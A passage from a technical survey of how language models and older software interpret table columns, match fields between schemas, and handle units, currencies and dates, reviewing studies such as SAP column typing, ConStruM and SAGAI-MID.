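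A model can still make a good guess. If 80% of suppliers who send such files quote prices before tax, "excludes tax" is the best answer, and it will be wrong for one file in five. No model can do better on this text alone. Let *p* be the share of such files with prices before tax, and *q* the probability that the model gives that answer. The model receives the same text in both cases, so *q* is the same in both, and its error rate is

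*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

The error rate is never lower than the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 20% here. A more capable model might estimate *p* more accurately, but it would not get below 20% unless someone supplied a fact from outside the table, such as a line of documentation, an earlier invoice or an answer from the supplier.

### Company data

Private company data combines most of these difficulties. In the SAP tables that Bodensohn and colleagues tested, 43% of the cells are empty and the names are abbreviations. The types are also very specific, such as "Amount Difference in Local Currency". The main experiment made the task harder in stages. The researchers first offered the models about 200 types to choose from, as public tests do, then all 5,089 types in the dataset. Finally they scored the models on columns that the customer had added to SAP's standard tables. The F1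 scores were:

| Model | Public sports tables | SAP, 200 types | SAP, 5,089 types | SAP, customer's own columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Bodensohn and colleagues describe the results on customer-defined columns as near zero, which is true of three models but less so of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores were already low with 200 types, so the drop at 5,089 types may look mild, even though GPT-4o lost more than half of its score.

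The gap between public and company data is real, but the first two columns of the table exaggerate it. The types in the sports tables come directly from the column names, so a model that sees the names has almost been given the answers. The comparison without names is fairer. In it, GPT-4o scored 0.57 on the sports tables and 0.04 on SAP's. The low SAP score is also partly due to how the researchers prompted the model. When GPT-4o saw the whole table with column names but labelled one column per request, its score rose from 0.27 to 0.52, and the cost for the dataset rose from $4.37 to $53.85.

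All four models are now superseded, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do on SAP's standard tables. SAP's customer data is confidential, so outsiders can't simply repeat the test. Bodensohn and colleagues instead published a set of sports tables made wide, sparse and cryptic to imitate that data, and GPT-4o scored 0.42 on them. The difficulty seems to persist in newer work. In 2026, Chen, Mills and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to query Intel's telemetry data, still named large schemas and in-house terminology as obstacles.

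Better models will probably improve more on SAP's standard columns than on columns a customer has added. SAP documents its standard tables publicly, and models have learned some of that documentation. When Bodensohn and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a table's name and asked for its columns, it scored 0.23 on standard columns that appear in ten or more tables and 0.00 on customer-defined ones. A column that one company added and never documented publicly is unlikely to be in any model's training data. A more capable model can make better use of the column's name and the surrounding columns, but if those fit several readings, it faces the same limit as with the price list.

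A second study found a smaller gap. Kayali, Wenz and colleagues, in *Mind the Data Gap* (2025), built a benchmark called Goby from the data of an event-marketing business. It has 1,187 tables and 23,203 columns, about 40% of them with labels that the company's team had assigned. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 13B, both long superseded, and compared the results with an earlier study's scores on VizNet, a collection of public tables:

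| | Goby | VizNet |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 77.1% | 91.2% |
| Recall | 70.0% | 88.8% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Goby is less private than the SAP data. Its contents come from web pages and online services that list events, and only the collection and the labels belong to the company. Kayali and colleagues say the subject needs no proprietary knowledge. This probably explains much of why models scored 0.71 on Goby and far lower on the SAP data, even though the models tested on Goby were weaker.

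Public tests might overstate how well models handle company data, either because the models saw the test tables during training or because company data differs from their training data. Kayali and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, citing earlier work in which models did about as well on public tables published after their training as on older ones.

They also report that arranging the labels in a tree, with latitude and longitude under "location", for example, and showing the model the whole tree raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.85. However, the scoring for this experiment also counted an answer as correct if it sat directly under the same branch as the right one. As worded, that rule would accept "latitude" for a column of longitudes, a mistake that puts every event in the wrong place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the scoring.

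### What documentation adds

Documentation is the obvious way to supply what names and values leave out, but giving a model more text does not reliably help. Bodensohn and colleagues tested this with SIGNAL, an SAP query language that resembles SQL, the standard database language, but differs in some rules. They had models translate 200 requests into SIGNAL, first with only a short instruction, then with three example queries, and then with the examples and the language's documentation:

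| Model | Instruction only | With examples | With examples and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 29% | 35% |

Adding the documentation lowered the accuracy of three of the four models. They often took column names from the explanations and used them as if they were part of the request. GPT-4o also kept writing ordinary SQL where the prompt told it not to. The experiment was about the rules of a language rather than the meaning of fields, but a model might similarly keep to a field's common meaning even when a company's documentation gives an unusual one.

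Short, specific documentation seems to work better. In the experiment by Khoeurn and colleagues, one version of the agent could look up a business term and get back the exact table and column behind it. Another had a tool that wrote the query for the agent and revealed the column names in the process. The plain lookup did better in all eight settings, significantly so in six. An entry such as "`price`: unit price before tax" would likewise clarify the supplier's price list, provided someone writes it and it is accurate.

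### Sorting the errors by cause

It would be useful to know how many of a model's errors on tables come from misunderstanding a column. The largest attempt to sort such errors is in MMTU. OpenAI's o4-mini answered the benchmark's questions and got about 11,000 wrong. Xing and colleagues then had the same model inspect each of those questions with its correct answer and assign the error to a category. They also sorted a much smaller sample by hand, ten questions from each of the 25 tasks:

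| Category | Sorted by o4-mini | Sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and coding | 40.3% | 28% |
| Understanding the table | 25.6% | 38% |
| Knowledge | 16.4% | 18% |
| Other | 11.7% | 15% |

The two methods disagree about the most common cause. Sampling may explain some of the disagreement, because the manual sample gives each task equal weight while o4-mini's count gives more weight to tasks with many errors. But a model that misread a table once may misread it again when it explains the mistake, and may then label the misreading as faulty reasoning. The figures from o4-mini are also inconsistent, because misaligned rows or columns account for 28.3% of all errors, while table understanding, the category that contains them, accounts for only 25.6%.

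MMTU, like the audit by Yan and colleagues, has no category for misread fields, so even a perfect sorting would not have isolated them. Many would probably count as "semantically incorrect code", along with plain programming mistakes. Xing and colleagues do report one error specific to naming fields. When labeling columns, models that reason at length before answering tended to invent type names that were not in the reference list. A program can catch those by checking each label against the list.

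## Matching fields between two sources

Besides labeling each column, a company that receives a supplier's file usually has to decide which of its own fields the column belongs in. This second task is called schema matching, and a wrong match puts real values under the wrong heading.

In a 1986 survey of methods for merging databases, Batini, Lenzerini and Navathe separated naming conflicts from structural ones. Naming conflicts occur when two databases use different names for the same thing (`client` and `customer`) or the same name for different things. Structural conflicts occur when they organise the same facts differently, so that an address is a single field in one database and a table in the other. Shared names are more dangerous here because they lead a matcher to pair fields that mean different things, whereas different names mostly cause it to miss a pair.

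### Scoring and selecting pairs

Classical matching software compares every field in one source with every field in the other and gives each pair a score, usually between 0 and 1. In their 2001 survey, Rahm and Bernstein sorted the methods by the evidence they use. Some use only the schema, meaning the names, descriptions, data types and arrangement of the fields, while others use the stored values. Most practical systems combine several scores for each pair and then select matches.

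An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A supplier's invoice file has the fields `total` (the amount before tax), `tax` and `payable` (the amount including tax). The customer's table has `net`, `vat` and `total`, where `total` includes tax. The supplier's `total` therefore belongs in `net`, `tax` in `vat`, and `payable` in `total`.

The software first compares the field names. One simple method adds markers to both ends of each name, cuts the result into overlapping runs of three characters, and divides twice the number of shared runs by the total number of runs in the two names. *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues, 2024) uses this method as a baseline. The two fields called `total` score 1. `tax` and `total` share only the run for an initial "t", so they score 2 × 1 / (5 + 7) = 0.17. All other pairs score 0.

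Next come the values. Amounts with and without tax cover nearly the same range, so those pairs might score 0.8 or 0.9, while the much smaller tax amounts resemble only each other. For structure, suppose the software considers just the order of the columns and gives 1 for the same position, 0.5 for neighbouring positions and 0 otherwise. It then weights names at 0.5, values at 0.3 and structure at 0.2. The two `total` fields get 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74, and the correct pair, `total` and `net`, gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.47. The full matrix is:

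| Supplier's field | `net` | `vat` | `total` (with tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` (before tax) | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| `tax` | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| `payable` | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

A common selection rule takes the highest score first and uses each field only once. It wrongly pairs the two `total` fields, then correctly pairs `tax` with `vat`. Only `payable` and `net` are left, so it wrongly pairs those too. Choosing the set of three pairs with the highest sum gives the same result, by 1.45 to 1.41. Adding up the columns would expose this particular swap, but software that scores fields pair by pair doesn't do this.

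A looser rule might keep every pair above 0.3. It would return all three correct pairs plus the false one. That list would help a person who can review it, but a program that requires one destination per field couldn't use it.

Equal weights would have produced the right pairs in this example, but if the supplier had listed its columns in the opposite order, equal weights would have favoured the false pair even more strongly. *Prompt-Matcher* (2024) cites a comparison in which no single matching method consistently beat the others across datasets. That is a good reason to combine methods, but it also means nobody knows the best weights for a new pair of files in advance.

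In a 2003 paper, Kang and Naughton proposed a way to match tables whose column names and values are both unreadable. Their method measures how strongly each column depends on every other column within each table, then looks for the pairing of columns that makes the two patterns most alike. For example, a postcode column that largely determines the city column will show that dependence even if both contain only codes. But the method cannot distinguish prices before tax from prices including tax when there is a single tax rate, because one is then a fixed multiple of the other and both have exactly the same dependence on every other column.

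### The cost of correcting a list of matches

When Do, Melnik and Rahm reviewed the published evaluations of matching software in 2002, they found that researchers had used different test data and different measures, and had allowed for different amounts of manual work. The scores were therefore hard to compare. One measure they discussed, which Melnik and colleagues had introduced, estimates how much work a list of proposed matches saves. It is called Overall:

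Overall = recall × (2 − 1/precision)

The formula comes from counting corrections. Let *T* be the number of true pairs, *C* the number of correct proposals and *W* the number of wrong ones. Someone fixing the list has to delete *W* pairs and add the *T* − *C* missing ones. Without the software, the same person would have to add all *T*. The share of work saved is

1 − (*W* + *T* − *C*)/*T* = (*C* − *W*)/*T*

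and substituting the definitions of precision and recall gives the formula above. The result is positive only when correct proposals outnumber wrong ones, that is, when precision is above 50%. Below that, correcting the list takes more steps than starting afresh. In the invoice example, the one-to-one rule got one pair right and two wrong, so its Overall is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. The looser rule scores (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67.

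The more common F1 score can hide this. *PoWareMatch* (Shraga and Gal, 2021) gives a small purchase-order example in which a name comparison with a low threshold proposes seven pairs and finds three of the four true ones. Its F1 is 0.55, but its Overall is −0.25.

The Overall measure rests on rough assumptions. It gives deletions and additions the same weight, although finding a missing pair in two large schemas usually takes longer than deleting a wrong one. It also leaves out the time spent checking correct pairs and any errors the reviewer misses.

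### How reliable human matchers are

Researchers long treated human answers as the standard against which to judge software. Shraga and Gal tested this with 175 science and engineering students, who made 7,618 decisions while matching two purchase-order schemas with 142 and 46 fields. The average participant had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.29. The spread was very wide:

| Participants | Precision | Recall |
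|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Worst tenth | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The students also rated their confidence in each match from 0 to 1. These ratings were a weak guide to whether a match was correct, with a correlation of only 0.29. For the scores of a leading automatic matcher, the correlation was 0.27.

*Learning to Characterize Matching Experts* (Shraga, Amir and Gal, 2020) reports similar figures for 140 students and 7,716 decisions, with an average precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.33. On average, a student's mean confidence differed from their actual precision by 0.33. For students who underestimated themselves, the gap was only 0.11, so most of the large errors were overconfidence. The two samples appear to overlap, since they share a task and have identical average exam scores, so they should not be counted as independent confirmation.

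The results also don't apply directly to professionals. The students had taken a database course, but only 14% rated their knowledge of the subject above the lowest of five levels, and none had seen the schemas before. An engineer matching tables from their own company should do better, though neither study measured how much better.

Part of the problem is how people search. Shraga and Gal report that Ackerman, Gal and colleagues (2019) found, in *A Cognitive Model of Human Bias in Matching*, that the longer people look for a matching field, the less confident they are in the one they settle for. Agreement between people was a better guide, because pairs that many participants chose were more often correct.

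Shraga and Gal used such clues to filter the students' answers. They trained a neural network on each decision's confidence, the time it took, the number of other participants who agreed and the score from an automatic matcher. On the purchase-order task, the network raised precision from 0.55 to at least 0.97. But the training and test participants had matched the same two schemas, so the network could rely on other people's answers about the same pairs. On a different task with 34 new participants, precision rose from 0.62 to between 0.81 and 0.88, which is probably closer to what to expect with a new pair of sources.

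### How much of the schema a language model should see

Narayan and colleagues showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could match fields and do other data-cleaning tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. Since then, much of the research has been about what else to put in the prompt. Parciak and colleagues tested this on hospital data, matching fields in MIMIC-IV, a public set of patient records, to fields in OMOP, a standard format that lets hospitals pool their data. Nine pairs of tables gave 1,839 possible pairs of fields, of which 49 were true matches. The prompts included names and descriptions but no values.

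| What each prompt contained | Model | Mean F1 | Correct pairs found (of 49) | Pairs proposed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, names compared by spelling | none | 0.34 | 19.0 | 77.0 | −0.80 |
| One field from each side | GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 9.8 | 21.8 | −0.04 |
| One source field, all target fields | GPT-4 | 0.52 | 28.2 | 63.8 | −0.15 |
| All source fields, one target field | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 38.4 | 84.0 | −0.15 |
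| All fields from both sides | GPT-4 | 0.47 | 21.8 | 42.6 | 0.02 |

(The Overall values follow from the two columns of counts. Parciak and colleagues did not report them.)

The evidence that too little context hurts is fairly clear. A model that saw one field from each side did worse than the spelling comparison, and GPT-3.5 improved once it saw every field from one side. It is less clear that too much context hurts, because a model given all fields from both sides also had to write a list of pairs instead of a list of names. Parciak and colleagues acknowledge that this more complex output probably contributed to the drop in performance.

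Parciak and colleagues recommend pooling the results of the two middle settings for practical use. Together these settings found 39.4 of the 49 true pairs among 96.8 proposals, which gives a poor Overall score of −0.37. The researchers reason that a person would have to inspect about 97 pairs instead of 1,839. Their reasoning seems a better guide than the Overall score for this task, because most of the effort lies in finding the true pairs, but it holds only if somebody inspects the proposals. In an unattended pipeline, even the setting with the best F1 would have accepted about 46 false pairs along with 38 true ones.

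Some of those false pairs are defensible. Parciak and colleagues counted a pair as true only if each value on one side determines the value on the other. By this rule, `admittime` does not match `visit_start_datetime`, because the official conversion combines it with another field. Other errors were plainly misreadings. The model tended to match two fields just because both recorded the time of an event, even when the descriptions showed that the events were different.

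To limit hallucinations, they sent every prompt three times and kept only majority answers. How much this helped is unknown, since they report no results without voting. The 46 or so false pairs remained because each had received at least two of the three votes. Since the model repeated these mistakes, taking more votes would probably not have removed them.

### Selecting the context

*ConStruM* (Chen, Zhang and Jagadish, 2026) gives better evidence on the effect of too much context. It starts with an example from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital data. The field `CHARTTIME` holds the time of an observation, and a target schema might offer both `observation_time` and `recorded_time`. Either match looks possible until the model's context includes the neighbouring field `STORETIME`, which holds the time when staff entered or validated the observation. If `STORETIME` matches `recorded_time`,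 `CHARTTIME` must match `observation_time`.

To test such cases, they used two long-running American household surveys that issue a new questionnaire every few years. The task was to find each field's equivalent in a later questionnaire. They deliberately chose fields whose wording was almost identical to that of another field in the same questionnaire, so that the text alone could not settle the match. GPT-5.4 made 415 decisions under each condition:

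| What GPT-5.4 saw | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| The text of the field and of 20 candidates | 51.6% |
| All fields of both questionnaires | 84.3% |
| Selected context | 95.4% |

The ConStruM system prepares the context before any matching begins. It has the model summarise small groups of neighbouring fields, then larger groups, up to the whole questionnaire. It also finds fields with nearly the same wording and has the model write a short note on how they differ. The final prompt for each decision contains the candidates, the summaries of their sections, and these notes.

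The comparison with the full questionnaires could still reflect other differences between the two procedures, so Chen and colleagues ran a control with identical candidates and instructions. Selected context gave 96.1% correct matches and the full list of fields gave 83.4%. In 57 cases only the selected context led to the right answer, and in 4 cases only the full list did. So even a strong recent model can overlook the relevant field when it is shown all of them. Selecting context cost about $87 for both surveys, compared with $46 for showing the model every field. The improvement also depends on the model. On one of the surveys, GPT-5.4 went from 54.0% to 100%, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which had to write its own summaries and notes, went only from 40.9% to 48.8%.

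These surveys are stress tests, and the benefit almost disappeared on more ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues added the same kind of context to their reconstruction of *Matchmaker* (2024), a system that breaks matching into several model calls. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 61.9% on matching MIMIC-III to OMOP and stayed at 68.4% on a synthetic patient dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that *Matchmaker* may already supply most of the useful information. If so, missing context doesn't explain most of the remaining errors, which affect roughly a third of the decisions, and the study doesn't identify what does.

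A more elaborate procedure can partly compensate for a weaker model, but not in every case. In its own tests, *Matchmaker* with GPT-3.5 performed about as well as ReMatch, a simpler matcher, with GPT-4. On the two surveys, however, the reconstruction of *Matchmaker* got only 43.9% right, less than the plain prompt with 20 candidates. The surveys' field names had been masked, so *Matchmaker* had to work with names generated from near-identical descriptions.

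### From single tables to whole databases

Most early tests matched one table with another. A real migration involves many tables at once, so the matcher must also decide which table a field belongs in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMATCH*, compared both situations. Their system has a model merge related columns into broader concepts, choose the relevant tables, match the concepts, and then return to the individual columns. They ran it with GPT-4o-mini and compared it with several older systems, including COMA, a classical matcher from 2002. The F1 scores were:

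| Task | COMA | LLMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of single tables | 0.57–0.91 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Two banks, nine tables each | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Two film databases | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Five healthcare databases to OMOP | 0.01–0.13 | 0.30–0.37 |

On single tables the classical software was still competitive, and on one of the four pairs it scored 0.91 to the language model's 0.83. The model's clearest advantage was on the databases with many tables, but its healthcare scores were too low for unattended use. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o-mini, which is a small model, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

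Results from different schema-matching evaluations are still hard to compare, a problem that Do, Melnik and Rahm raised in 2002. LLMatch had an F1 score of 0.33 on matching MIMIC-III to OMOP, while the *Matchmaker* reconstruction scored 61.3% on a task built from the same two schemas. The systems used different models, and the scores measure different things. The 61.3% is the share of fields with a known partner for which the system named an accepted one, whereas F1 also penalises false pairs. The two figures therefore don't show that one system is nearly twice as good as the other.

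### A task with complete matching

In *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain*, Petrovic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-122B, convert descriptions of vehicle hardware within and between two engineering notations, Ecore and SysML v2. Both models mapped 100% of the equivalent elements in all four scenarios, two within a notation and two between notations.

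The task was much easier than the hospital or survey ones. The target had only 27 elements, so it fitted easily in the prompt, and the names on the two sides were nearly the same. In the published example, `Camera` corresponds to `CameraSensor`, `Lidar` to `LidarSensor`, `fieldOfView` to `fov`, and `range` to `range`. The target also kept cameras and laser sensors in separate classes, which removed one possible confusion, because both have a field called `resolution` that holds "1920x1080" for the camera and "0.2" for the laser sensor.

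The scoring was also lenient. Petrovic and colleagues measured the share of semantically equivalent elements that the model mapped, a form of recall, so elements with no equivalent and false matches did not affect the score. They conclude that the main limitation of current models is strict syntax rather than semantic understanding. That fairly describes this experiment, but a small target with familiar names was unlikely to reveal a problem with understanding.

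The errors that did occur were visible. When the target was SysML v2, between 20% and 60% of the outputs broke the notation's rules, which a validator can catch, but it would not have caught two swapped numeric fields. Even when the fields are matched correctly, the value can be wrong, since a `range` of 200.0 can be copied unchanged into a field that expects another unit.

### Fields with no counterpart

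The hardest question in matching is whether a field has a match at all. A system needs only one good candidate to establish a match, but it has to rule out every candidate, including plausible ones, to establish that there is none.

A minimum score does not solve this, because a field with no counterpart can still closely resemble another field. Suppose that in the invoice example the first column of the customer's table held a due date instead of `net`. The supplier's `total`, the amount before tax, would then have no counterpart, but its score with the customer's `total` would still be 0.74. The two remaining correct pairs score 0.47 each, so any threshold high enough to reject the false pair would also reject both of them.

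The results of Parciak and colleagues are consistent with this, because many of their source fields had no valid partner. In five of the nine table pairs, there was at most one true match for every two source fields. GPT-4's best setting had a precision of 0.21 to 0.50 on these five, compared with 0.44 to 1.00 on the other four. In the most extreme pair, hospital admissions and diagnosed conditions, 16 source fields had only two true matches. The model found both and typically added six false ones. Any match proposed for a field without a partner is false, so part of the drop in precision would occur even if the model were no more error-prone on these tables.

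The models could have expressed doubt, since the prompt told them to leave out any field they lacked the information to decide on. In the setting with the best F1, GPT-4 still gave a majority verdict on 99.2% of all pairs. Most of those verdicts correctly rejected obviously unrelated fields. Parciak and colleagues count this decisiveness as an advantage over GPT-3.5, which left most pairs undecided in the same setting. But it is also a drawback for someone relying on flags, because the false matches were firm answers too, and a reviewer had nothing to distinguish them from the true ones.

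People may have the same weakness. Ackerman and colleagues found that people accept less convincing matches the longer they search. They would search longest for a field that has no match, so they may be especially likely to accept a wrong one there. This is an inference from the general finding, because the published averages do not separate out such fields.

Wang and colleagues argue that for most industrial uses, avoiding missed matches matters more than avoiding false ones. This makes sense when an engineer reviews the proposed matches, especially since the paper cites estimates of up to 500 hours for two experts to align one pair of schemas by hand. Without a reviewer, avoiding false matches should often take priority, because a false match fills a column with believable values, while a missed match usually leaves it empty, which someone may notice.

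Chen and colleagues kept only survey fields with a known equivalent in the later questionnaire, and the system had to choose a match every time, so their study doesn't test what happens when a field has no equivalent. A researcher could test this directly with their data by deleting the correct field from the later questionnaire, repeating the question and allowing "none" as an answer. In one of the two surveys, 222 of the 225 correct answers have a near-duplicate among the other fields, so a plausible wrong match would almost always remain.

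## Units, scales, currencies and dates

A model can match a field to the right counterpart and still misread its value. In 1999, NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor supplied figures in pounds of force and the navigators took them to be in newtons, according to a newspaper report reproduced in *Semantic Integration* (2002), a set of MIT Sloan lecture slides. Both sides knew what the field was, but a bare number doesn't show its unit, and a pound of force is about 4.45 newtons.

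The slides come from an MIT group that had worked on this problem since the early 1990s under the name Context Interchange. Its software used no language model and involved no guessing. The project is useful here because it spells out everything a reader has to know before using a number, information that a language model has to infer.

### Storing a value with its context

*Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems* (Siegel, Sciore and Rosenthal, 1993) proposed that systems exchange *semantic values* instead of plain ones. A semantic value is a number or text together with a list of properties that give its context. In one example, the number 1.25 has the currency "US dollars" and the periodicity "quarterly", so it stands for a quarterly dividend of $1.25. Storage types can't record this context well, because a database would need a separate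 type for every combination, such as thousands of yen or millions of dollars.

Each property has a *conversion function* that converts a value from one setting to another. To express 40 feet in tens of inches, one function multiplies by 12 and another divides by 10, which gives 48. Either function can go first. The order matters for temperatures, because the formula adds a constant (°F = 1.8 × °C + 32). If a file gives 20°C as 2 with a scale factor of 10, the 2 has to be multiplied by 10 before it is converted to Fahrenheit, and the result is 68°F. Converting the 2 first and multiplying afterwards gives 356°F.

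Some conversions also require a decision that depends on how the data will be used. Siegel and colleagues consider a stock price that one system records as the latest trade and another as the latest closing price. Depending on its purpose, an application might reasonably estimate the closing price with a formula, ignore the difference, or disallow the comparison.

A component called the *context mediator* applies these functions. *Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1997) shows how it works with two invented databases. The first lists company revenues in the currency of each company's home country, with yen amounts in thousands and all others in single units. The second lists expenses in dollars. For the Japanese company NTT, the first database lists revenue of 1,000,000 and the second lists expenses of 5,000,000.

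A user asks which companies earned more than they spent. Without mediation, the software compares NTT's revenue of 1,000,000 with its expenses of 5,000,000 and returns an empty list, which looks like an ordinary answer. The mediator compares the declared contexts, finds that currency and scale differ, and rewrites the query before it runs. The rewritten query has separate branches for dollars, yen and all other currencies. The yen branch converts NTT's revenue from thousands of yen to dollars (1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600,000), and NTT appears in the result. The user can also ask the mediator which companies have different scale factors for revenue and expenses, without looking up any amounts.

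Each source's assumptions have to be described only once, so ten sources need ten descriptions rather than 45 pairwise comparisons. But a person has to write those descriptions, and the mediator can't use a file without one. A language model can still work with such a file, but only by guessing what the description would have contained.

### One company's profit in three databases

MIT Sloan uses real figures to show how far declared contexts go. Three financial information services, Disclosure, Datastream and Worldscope, listed the 1993 results of the carmaker Daimler-Benz. Their conventions show which number belongs to which service. Only Disclosure printed amounts in full, and only Worldscope converted them to dollars:

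| Service | Net income as printed | Unit | Net income in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 615,000,000 | German marks | DM 615,000,000 |
| Datastream | 614,995 | Thousands of marks | DM 614,995,000 |
| Worldscope | 346,577 | Thousands of dollars | $346,577,000 |

Outside sources support this assignment. IR Impact's *Foreign Figures* (1996) gives Daimler-Benz's net income as DM 615 million. The company's annual report, *Positioning for the future*, gives revenues of DM 97.7 billion, which agrees with the sales figures that Disclosure and Datastream printed.

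After adjusting for scale, the Disclosure and Datastream figures differ only by rounding. A reader who overlooked the scale factor would see one figure a thousand times larger than the other and would probably investigate. But if they overlooked the currency, they would conclude that Worldscope reported 44% less profit than Datastream, which is believable enough to go unquestioned.

Converting the currency does not quite reconcile the figures. Dividing Worldscope's dollars by Datastream's marks gives the exchange rate that would make them agree:

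| Item | Worldscope, thousands of dollars | Datastream, thousands of marks | Dollars per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56,268,168 | 97,736,992 | 0.576 |
| Net income | 346,577 | 614,995 | 0.564 |

The lecture gives a rate of 0.58 for 31 December 1993, which roughly fits the sales. If Worldscope had used one rate for both sales and net income, the two ratios would be the same. At the rate implied by the sales, Worldscope's net income figure converts to DM 602 million, 13 million less than the other services report. The figures are precise to the thousand, so rounding does not explain the 2% gap.

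The slides don't explain the gap. Worldscope may have used two exchange rates, but according to the lecture's list of conventions, it converts each amount at the rate for that amount's date, and both items cover the same year. A different definition of net income seems more likely. Worldscope might, for example, have left out profit belonging to outside shareholders of subsidiaries. A mediator that knew every currency and scale factor on the list would therefore still have returned a figure 2% away from the others.

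Accounting rules made a far larger difference. Daimler-Benz adopted US rules when it listed its shares in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *Daimler-Benz Reports Worst Performance Since WWII* (1994) reported a 1993 loss of $1.08 billion under those rules. That is about 1.9 billion marks at the lecture's rate. A field named `net_income_1993` could correctly hold either a profit or a loss, and converting units would not turn one into the other.

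Madnick and Zhu, of MIT's Sloan School, distinguish two kinds of conflict between data sources. In a *representational* conflict, the sources write the same quantity differently, for example in marks and in dollars. In an *ontological* conflict, they use the same term for slightly different quantities. Within a few minutes, they found four price-earnings ratios for DaimlerChrysler, ranging from 5.57 to 19.19. All four were correct, because the services reporting them counted earnings over different periods. A trader who read 19.19 on one service and 5.57 on another the next day might think the share had become a bargain.

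### Contexts that change over time

A column's unit can change partway down. Madnick and Zhu show IBM's share price on the Frankfurt exchange, which dropped abruptly at the start of 1999 while the price in New York stayed stable. Frankfurt had switched from marks to euros, at about 1.96 marks to the euro. Reading the whole column as marks makes the later prices look about half their true value, while reading it as euros makes the earlier prices look nearly double.

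Other changes are harder to see in the numbers. On 1 January 2005, Turkey introduced a new lira worth a million old ones. A price list in millions of old lira could switch to new lira without any digit changing. Madnick and Zhu also describe a profit field that excludes taxes until 1999 and includes them from 2000. A model might mistake the resulting jump for a real rise in profit.

The thing measured can also change while its name stays the same. Their table of carbon dioxide emissions has 24,055 units for Yugoslavia in 1991 and lists five successor states in 1992. One of these, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, emitted 12,202 units, and some sources shorten its name to "Yugoslavia". A program that continued the series by name would report that emissions had halved, although the five states together emitted 24,341 units, slightly more than the year before.

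### Letting a model do the conversion

A language model can take over the mediator's work in two ways. In *direct conversion*, the model rewrites each value itself. With a *generated converter*, the model writes a program that other software runs to convert the data.

Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, compared the two methods on farm data. They took the boundaries of 222 real fields, in a format based on the interface of the tractor maker John Deere, and had open-weight models convert them to GeoJSON, a common format for maps. Four versions of the task asked for progressively more. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, produced these shares of correct outputs over three runs:

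| Required output | Direct conversion | Generated converter |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Boundary and field ID | 99.5% | 91.3% |
| The same, plus area in hectares | 100% | 93.1% |
| The same, but area in acres | 0% | 75.2% |

The input gave the area in hectares, so only the last version needed a unit conversion. Every model tested by direct conversion failed that version on every attempt.

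That zero more likely reflects errors in long multiplication than a failure to understand units. The areas have up to 16 decimal places, and the scoring seems to have allowed almost no deviation, since Qwen's two failures with the simplest version came from rounding an area. A model that multiplied by the right factor but got the tenth decimal place wrong would count as wrong, even though the error is too small to matter in farming. When every model failed the acre version at first, Falcão and colleagues found that their reference answers had lost precision through repeated conversion. They regenerated the answers and repeated the test, and direct conversion still scored zero.

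The same strictness may have lowered the generated converters' scores. Llama 3 70B wrote programs that were right 89.6% of the time with hectares and 1.2% of the time with acres. A program that used 2.47 acres per hectare instead of 2.47105 would miss every reference answer by 0.04%.

One of the reference values is also doubtful. The published example gives 0.24788 acres as the expected output for 0.09215 hectares, but the correct conversion is about 0.2277 acres. Most of the other reference answers must be sound, because Qwen's programs matched three quarters of them.

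Most failures of the best model, Qwen, were silent. Its generated converters failed in 12.7% of all attempts, and in 92% of those failures the program ran and produced valid output with wrong content. Across all models, invalid JSON caused almost as many failures in direct conversion as wrong content did. Weak models often produced output that broke the software. The models tested were small, open and already dated by late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

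### Ten scenarios with newer models

In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) tested the same two methods with commercial models. SAGAI-MID is a program that intercepts messages between two services. It compares the services' schemas, has a model work out which fields correspond, and converts each message by one of the two methods. In their example, a weather service sends a `temperature_celsius` of 18.5, and the receiver expects `temp_f`, which should be 65.3. The units are in the field names, so this is easier than reading a file without a schema.

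They wrote ten scenarios, each with sample data and a correct output prepared by hand. Six models attempted every scenario three times with each method, with and without safeguards. An output counted as correct only if the whole message was right, with a tolerance of 0.01 for numbers. The averages over all six models were:

| Scenario | Direct conversion | Generated converter |
|---|---|---|
| Weather service, old to new version | 0.56 | 0.78 |
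| Sensor data, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Stock data, different capitalisation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Combining several sensors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dates to seconds since 1970 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
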